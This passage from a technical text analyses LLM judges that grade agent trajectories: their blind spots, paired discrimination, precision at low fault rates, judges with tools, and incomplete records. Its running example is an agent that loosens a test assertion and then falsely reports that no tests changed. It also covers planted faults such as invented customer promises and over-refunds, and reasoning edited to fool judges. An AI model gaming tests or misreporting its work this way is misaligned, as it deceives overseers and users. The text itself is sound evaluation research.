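### Replacing the criterion

A judge may also ignore the criterion and react to whatever looks bad. *TenetBench*, whose judge decides whether a chatbot's answer violates a clause in a professional code, tests for this by replacing the clause. It does so for 300 answers that the judge had found in violation, leaving the scenario, request and answer unchanged.

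With a clause from another profession's code, 91.3% of the verdicts changed to "not violated", compared with 68.7% with a different clause from the same code. The second figure is lower partly because some clauses from the same code also applied to the answer, so keeping the verdict was correct. A person who read 30 pairs from each group without seeing the verdicts found that 9 of the clauses from the same code applied, and none from another profession's code did.

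Two comparisons make the result more convincing. Three reruns with the original clause agreed on all 300 answers. When the clause changed, the judge's other findings, on whether the chatbot had carried out the request and whether it had refused or warned, changed in at most eight cases. The new clause therefore had little effect beyond the finding it should affect.

In 8.7% of cases, the judge did not change its verdict to "not violated" even when given a clause from another profession. The researchers suspected two fields in the prompt that described how the request conflicted with the original clause, but removing them left the share almost unchanged, at 9.0%. In some of these cases, the judge was probably reacting to the answer itself.

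The researchers added this test after their planned checks, and they tested only one direction. They did not check whether the judge's verdict changes from acceptable to violation when a clause that forbids the answer replaces the original. The test also can't show whether the judge relied on the words it quoted, because a judge could follow the clause and choose its quotation afterwards. Testing for that would require removing or changing the quoted words.

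A developer can run the same test on a trajectory judge. For the date-parsing agent, the new criterion could require reading the parser before editing it, which the agent did in step 1. If the judge still gives the agent a failing verdict, it isn't applying the criterion.

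## Errors that remain when every citation is accurate

A judge's verdict can be wrong even if the judge quotes real steps, makes only claims that those steps support, and bases the verdict on them. The judge may have overlooked another step or accepted the agent's account of its own work. The decisive event may also be missing from the trajectory.

### Evidence the judge overlooked

The rationale that cites "12 passed" in step 5 of the date-parsing trajectory, for example, doesn't mention the loosened assertion in step 4. If the judge claims only that all tests passed in the last run, its citation passes both the existence check and the support check, but a "pass" verdict is still wrong. To measure how often a judge overlooks evidence, a developer needs trajectories with known faults.

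Mohammadi built such a set from a simulated support desk that handles refund requests. The agent has seven tools and a written procedure, which requires it to verify the customer, look up the order, read the refund policy, confirm eligibility, refund exactly the authorised amount or escalate the case, and then reply. The software doesn't enforce the procedure, so an agent can issue a refund without checking eligibility.

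A script that always follows the procedure produced the faultless runs. To create a faulty run, a program changed one step of a faultless run and executed the edited list of calls again, so every observation came from the simulated desk. The set contains 100 faultless runs and 50 runs with each of these faults:

| Fault | What the agent does | Final reply |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong tool | Looks up the order again instead of reading the policy | Unchanged |
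| Invented argument | Requests the policy for a product code that it made up | Unchanged |
| Skipped check | Refunds the order total without confirming eligibility | Unchanged |
| Ignored observation | Refunds more than the authorised amount | Unchanged |
| Early stop | Stops before refunding or escalating | A holding message |
| Invented promise | Follows the procedure, then promises something untrue | One added sentence |

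The program made each change, so identifying which of the 400 runs were faulty, and at which step, required no human annotators.

Qwen2.5 14B judged the runs in three ways: from the request and final reply alone, from all the steps with an instruction to check each one, and by majority vote over three step-checking judgments. The smaller Llama 3.1 8B also checked every step. Constrained decoding enforced a JSON schema in which the judge first wrote its reasoning, then gave its verdict on whether the run was faulty, the first faulty step, the type of fault, and its confidence in the verdict. The schema for the judge that saw only the request and final reply had no field for the step number.

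### Why recall alone misleads

Recall is the share of faulty runs that a judge flags. The reply-only judge had a recall of up to 76% on a type of fault it could not see.

The 76% came from the judge's tendency to flag refunds in general. It flagged 13 of 17 faultless runs with a full refund and 10 of 17 with a restocking fee. It flagged none of the 50 faultless runs in which the purchase was too old, the item was non-refundable or the order belonged to someone else. Among the four fault types that leave the reply unchanged, recall was therefore highest for the two that can occur only when a refund is due.

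To correct for this, Mohammadi compares each faulty run with the faultless run it came from. The resulting measure is called paired discrimination:

Δ = (1/n) · Σ (yᵢ − yᵢ⁰)

Here yᵢ is 1 if the judge flags faulty run i and 0 if it doesn't, yᵢ⁰ is the same indicator for its faultless original, and n is the number of pairs. The score is 1 for a judge that flags every faulty run and no originals, and 0 for a judge that flags every run, even though the latter has 100% recall.

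| Judge | Recall | False alarm rate | Paired discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply only, 14B | 61.3% | 33% | +0.16 |
| Every step, 14B | 85.7% | 0% | +0.83 |
| Every step, majority of three | 84.3% | 1% | +0.81 |
| Every step, 8B | 99.0% | 100% | −0.01 |

The 8B judge has the highest recall of the four, but it can't tell faulty runs from faultless ones. The last column doesn't equal recall minus the false alarm rate, because it covers only the 251 faulty runs whose originals were among the 100 faultless runs. It also counts an original once for each faulty run made from it. For the reply-only judge, the difference is 12 percentage points.

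Grouping the faults by severity doesn't solve the problem. The reply-only judge's paired discrimination was only +0.39 for serious faults, those that led to a wrong refund or a missing escalation, and +0.05 for the rest. All of this discrimination came from the two fault types that change the reply. The judge flagged 84% of the serious faults and 45% of the others, but the 84% overstates how well it notices serious faults.

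Paired discrimination requires each faulty run to have a matching run without the fault, and real trajectories rarely come with one. A developer can sometimes make one by correcting the faulty step and rerunning the later calls.

### What the step-checking judge found

The 14B judge that checked every step flagged all 200 faults that left the reply unchanged and none of the 100 faultless runs. When it detected a fault in a step the agent had carried out, it always named the right step. However, it got the type of fault wrong in 74 of its 257 detections.

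The judge's results depended on its instruction as well as the steps it was given. In a later experiment, Mohammadi showed the same model every step but asked only whether the reply resolved the request. The judge still flagged all 100 improper refunds, but only 32 of the 50 invented product codes and six of the 50 repeated lookups. A judge asked only whether the date-parsing agent fixed the bug might also overlook step 4, so the prompt should also tell it to check whether the agent changed any tests.

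Early stops caused the 34 cases described earlier in which the judge gave a step number that was not in the trajectory and the software discarded it. The agent's last step was step 3, and the refund or escalation it never carried out would have been step 4.

In a rerun two months later, Mohammadi kept the original numbers. The judge flagged 44 early stops. It named step 4, the missing action, in 18 cases and step 3 in six. In the other 20, it named an earlier step or another step that didn't exist. So some of the impossible numbers referred to the missing action, while others were wrong. A separate field for absent actions would make it easier to tell them apart.

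### Precision when faults are rare

Three quarters of the runs in this test were faulty, far more than most developers would expect in practice. Precision, the share of flags that are right, depends on this proportion:

precision = p·s / (p·s + (1 − p)·f)

Here p is the share of runs that are faulty, s is recall and f is the false alarm rate. Suppose 50 of 1,000 runs are faulty (p = 5%), with the same mix of faults as in the test. The reply-only judge would correctly flag about 31 runs and wrongly flag about 314, for a precision of 9%.

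The step-checking judge would correctly flag about 43 runs, and its precision would be 100% if it raised no false alarms. But a judge that raises no false alarms on 100 faultless runs could still have an actual false alarm rate of 3.6%, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval. At that rate, it would wrongly flag about 34 of the 950 faultless runs, and its precision would be only about 55%.

Testing more faultless runs would narrow this range. If the judge raises no false alarms in n such runs, the upper end of the interval for its false-alarm rate is 1 − 0.025^(1/n). For precision to be at least 90% at that upper end, the judge would need to assess more than 700 faultless runs without a false alarm, assuming its recall stayed the same.

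The results also come from a single simulated support desk and two small models, so they may be a poor guide to how a frontier model would judge a long coding run. Each planted fault changes one step, while real agents often make several related mistakes. In 75 of the faulty runs, the reply stated the authorised refund although the agent had paid out more, which gave a judge that read the steps an extra clue. The step-checking judge also caught most of the planted early stops, but fewer than half of those that occurred when a language model ran the support desk. In that experiment, it also flagged four of the 47 runs that the rule-based checker had passed, because the agent had repeated a call.

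### Agent statements taken as fact

The same judge did badly on invented promises. It flagged nine of 50, although its instructions said that the reply may assert only what the observations support. The program used four invented sentences. The judge flagged the one about a 10-euro voucher all eight times it appeared, but flagged the other three, about a replacement, a courier and a cancelled subscription, only once in 42 runs. In the cancelled subscription case described earlier, it declared the run faultless with a confidence of 0.92.

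The judge mentioned the reply in 39 of its 41 rationales for missed promises, but it rarely compared the reply with the observations. Access to the steps therefore gave it almost no advantage on this fault. Its paired discrimination was +0.18, compared with +0.16 for the judge that was given only the request and the reply.

Repeating the judgement didn't help either. The majority vote of three runs missed 42 of the 50 invented promises, and in 32 of those 42 cases no run had flagged the trajectory. The rule-based checker missed all 50 because none of its rules checked the reply.

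A judge makes the same mistake if it passes the date-parsing agent because step 6 says that "no tests were changed".

An agent's stated reasoning, like its replies, can mislead a judge. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) reports that changing agents' stated reasoning, but not their actions or observations, raised judges' false positive rates by up to 90%.

If the schema has a source field, a program can catch the simplest cases. It can mark a claim about the tests as unsupported when all the evidence for it comes from the agent's thoughts or replies. The quotation from step 6 would then count only as evidence of what the agent told the user, which is still useful because a false report to the user is itself a fault.

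### Listing the observable evidence first

*EVIDENT* goes further by excluding the agent's statements from the evidence from the start. It tests agents on 220 tasks using real English and Korean websites. In one example, an agent was asked what the health website WebMD says about burnout, and it answered that WebMD recognises it as a real medical condition. But the agent had seen only a page of search results on loosely related topics, such as "Diabetes Burnout", and the statement was not on the screen.

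For each task, people list what the agent must verify, without prescribing an answer or a route through the website. For example, if a user wants compact furniture for occasional guests, the agent must verify that a piece can serve as a bed and suits a small room. Two annotators independently wrote such lists and agreed on 48 of 50 tasks. The lists also help keep the judge from overlooking evidence, because it has to look for each entry.

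The judge first records what the screenshots show, and doesn't count the agent's thoughts as evidence. It then checks the agent's claims and the required items against this record. The support must be explicit, so the judge must mark a claim as unsupported if its explanation needs a word such as "likely" or "implies".

The result can differ greatly from an ordinary success rate. An agent based on Gemini 3 Flash gave a useful answer on 83.2% of the tasks, but it had seen all the required evidence and made only supported main claims on just 48.6%. On another 21.8%, it had seen the evidence but made claims that went beyond it, and on 12.7% it had never seen some of the required evidence. Three people reviewed the 27 trajectories in the last group, and all three agreed that evidence was missing in 25.

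Extracting the evidence first also raised the judge's agreement with human labels. Using the extracted text, the same model agreed with people on 89% to 97% of trajectories, depending on their length, compared with 58% to 72% when it worked directly from screenshots.

Later steps can't recover anything the first step misses. In one case, a product photo supported the agent's answer, but the judge couldn't verify the claim because it hadn't recorded the relevant details. The judge can also accept weak evidence. In a worked example about an online course, it accepted the title as proof of what the course covers, although the requirement was for a description or curriculum. The researchers corrected this by hand.

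For the date-parsing agent, the judge would first list the parser edit, the failed test, the loosened assertion and the final test run. It would then compare this list with the three claims in step 6. The evidence supports the claim that all 12 tests pass, contradicts the claim that no tests were changed, and doesn't establish that the parser is fixed.

*EVIDENT* forbids its judge from using the agent's actions as evidence, which would need to change for coding agents. The rule works on websites because the next screenshot usually shows the effect of a click. In the date-parsing trajectory, though, the new assertion appears only in the edit command, and the observation confirms only that the edit succeeded. The judge therefore has to accept tool calls as evidence of what the agent tried to do, and use observations to check whether it worked.

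### Events that the trajectory does not record

Suppose the date-parsing agent had loosened the assertion by running a script in step 4 instead of editing the test file directly, and the trajectory recorded only the script's name and the word "done". A judge could cite every step accurately and still pass the agent, because the trajectory would not show the change to the assertion.

*A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways evidence can be missing. The trajectory may omit something about the environment, such as the contents of a file or database. Or the verdict may depend on outside facts the judge doesn't know, such as the current guidelines for a medical treatment.

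A better model doesn't necessarily make up for missing evidence. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) tested how well three judges found errors in generated text, with and without the source document. The most expensive judge cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest. Without the source, the judges' balanced accuracy was between 56.5% and 58.7%, where guessing would give 50%. With the source, it was between 77.5% and 79.5%.

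Feedback from a judge that lacks evidence can also do harm. In another experiment, a model revised its answers in response to feedback from a judge that hadn't seen the task's instructions. The share of instructions the answers satisfied fell from 84% to 70%. When the model was told to revise but given no feedback, the share rose to 87%.

Kumar and colleagues also numbered the sentences of the source and required the judge to cite one for every complaint. The average number of false complaints fell from 3.36 to 2.88. This is some evidence that citations reduce invented criticism, although the test didn't separate the effect of the requirement from that of the numbering, and the judge was reading ordinary text rather than a trajectory.

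### Judges that inspect the environment

A judge with tools can look for missing evidence itself. You and colleagues describe this as a loop. An ordinary judge computes its verdict once, from the material x and the context C that it is given:

v = J(x, C)

A judge with tools starts with the same material as its state s₀. At each turn t it chooses an action aₜ, such as opening a file, and receives an observation oₜ. It then updates its state, and gives its verdict after the last turn T:

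sₜ₊₁ = u(sₜ, aₜ, oₜ), v = g(s_T)

If a script had changed the date parser's tests, such a judge could compare the test file with the original and find the loosened assertion. It could also run the original tests on the final parser.

*AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of judge on 516 trajectories from 155 tasks involving web research, files and databases, and office software. For web research, the judge could open the pages that the agent had cited. For the other tasks, the researchers repeated the agent's recorded actions to recreate the final state of the environment, which the judge could then explore.

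They scored the judges by F1, which combines precision and recall into one number with a maximum of 100:

| Judge | Trajectory only | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 59.0 | 72.4 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 64.5 | 77.3 |

Gemini 3 Pro scored 75.1, the highest of any judge without tools. Tools raised DeepSeek V3.2's score above that and brought GPT-5 mini's close to it.

Some individual results are weaker than the averages. On file tasks, DeepSeek V3.2 wrongly passed 49.8% of the failed runs without tools and 49.3% with them. Its score rose because it recognised more of the successful runs. On spreadsheet tasks, tools reduced the share of failed runs that GPT-5 mini passed from 36.8% to 8.8%. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score on file tasks fell from 69.8 to 62.7 when it had tools, although it improved on the other two kinds of task it was tested on.

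Most errors occurred after the judge had found the evidence. On file tasks, about 56% of DeepSeek V3.2's errors came from misreading what a tool returned, and 37% from faulty reasoning about correct evidence. In one case, an agent had to move all files with duplicate content into a folder, but it left one copy of each outside. The judge found the copies left outside and considered the correct reading of the task, but passed the agent because the agent's interpretation was "defensible".

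Another error shows why a program should compare the verdict with the reasons. An agent had to rename a file to `answer.html`. The judge searched for the file, found that it didn't exist and said the agent had failed to create it, but the recorded verdict was a pass. Shi and colleagues suspect that the judge ran out of tokens or that the software read the wrong part of its answer.

Judges with tools also cost substantially more, according to Shi and colleagues, whose budget limited the full comparison with tools to two models. They tried four others on only part of the benchmark. Each office task needed its own cloud machine to recreate the agent's work. Raising the judge's turn limit improved its score, especially when the limit was low, but every turn adds to the cost. A developer could save money by running an ordinary judge first and using tools only when it returns "unclear" or lists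 missing evidence.

Inspecting the final state can't recover every event. If an agent loosened a test and later restored it, the test file would look untouched. An agent that read a confidential file might leave no trace. The judge therefore needs the trajectory as well. The software also has to save the judge's own tool calls and observations as numbered steps, so that people can check citations of what the judge found itself. The judge should work on a copy of the environment so that it can't alter the evidence.

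### When a judge trusts an incomplete record

Software often adds a summary to a trajectory, such as a list of changed files. Suppose the list for the date-parsing agent contains only the parser, although step 4 shows an edit to the test file. The judge's input includes step 4, but the judge may rely on the list instead.

Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, tested a similar situation with technical standards for the internet. A judge had to decide whether an answer cited a standard that a newer one had already replaced. It saw the titles, dates and abstracts of both standards, but no sentence announcing the replacement. In some tests it also received a line from a record of replacements.

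With a correct record, the judges caught 47 or 48 of the 48 outdated citations. The researchers then deleted half of the replacements from the record, so that it listed 24 outdated standards as "in force". The table shows how many of these 24 each judge caught:

| Judge | No record | Incomplete record | Incomplete record with a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 23 |
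| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 5 |

Every judge did worse with the incomplete record than with no record. In 75 of the 77 misses, the judge reported no problems, so a checker would have had no claim or citation to examine. The result was similar when the researchers deleted a different random half of the replacements.

The record could mislead the judges even when everything in it was true. When "in force" was replaced with the true statement "no replacement recorded", Gemini caught 6 of the 24, GPT-5.5 caught 10, Claude caught 11 and Gemma caught none. The judges seem to have treated the absence of an entry as evidence that nothing had happened.

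Warning the judges that the record might omit replacements helped three of the four catch most of the errors that the incomplete record had made them miss, but it also brought back false alarms. Some standards in the test had been updated by a newer one but not replaced, so citing them was still correct. With the incomplete record and no warning, GPT-5.5 and Gemini flagged none of these 48 citations. With the warning, they flagged eight and six, the same numbers as with no record. The warning may have led the judges to ignore the whole record, including the parts that were correct.

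Shah and colleagues also let the judges report a conflict between the record and the texts. Gemini used this option for 14 of the 24 outdated citations, Gemma for three, GPT-5.5 for two and Claude for none. A field for conflicting sources may therefore help with some judges but not others.

These judges were reading about standards, so the size of the effect may differ for trajectories. The results still suggest that developers should leave out summaries they can't keep complete. Where the software has cut or lost part of a trajectory, it could mark the exact place, for example with "output of this script not recorded" in step 4. Shah and colleagues tested only general warnings, but a specific marker might cause fewer false alarms because it would show which steps the judge can still rely on.
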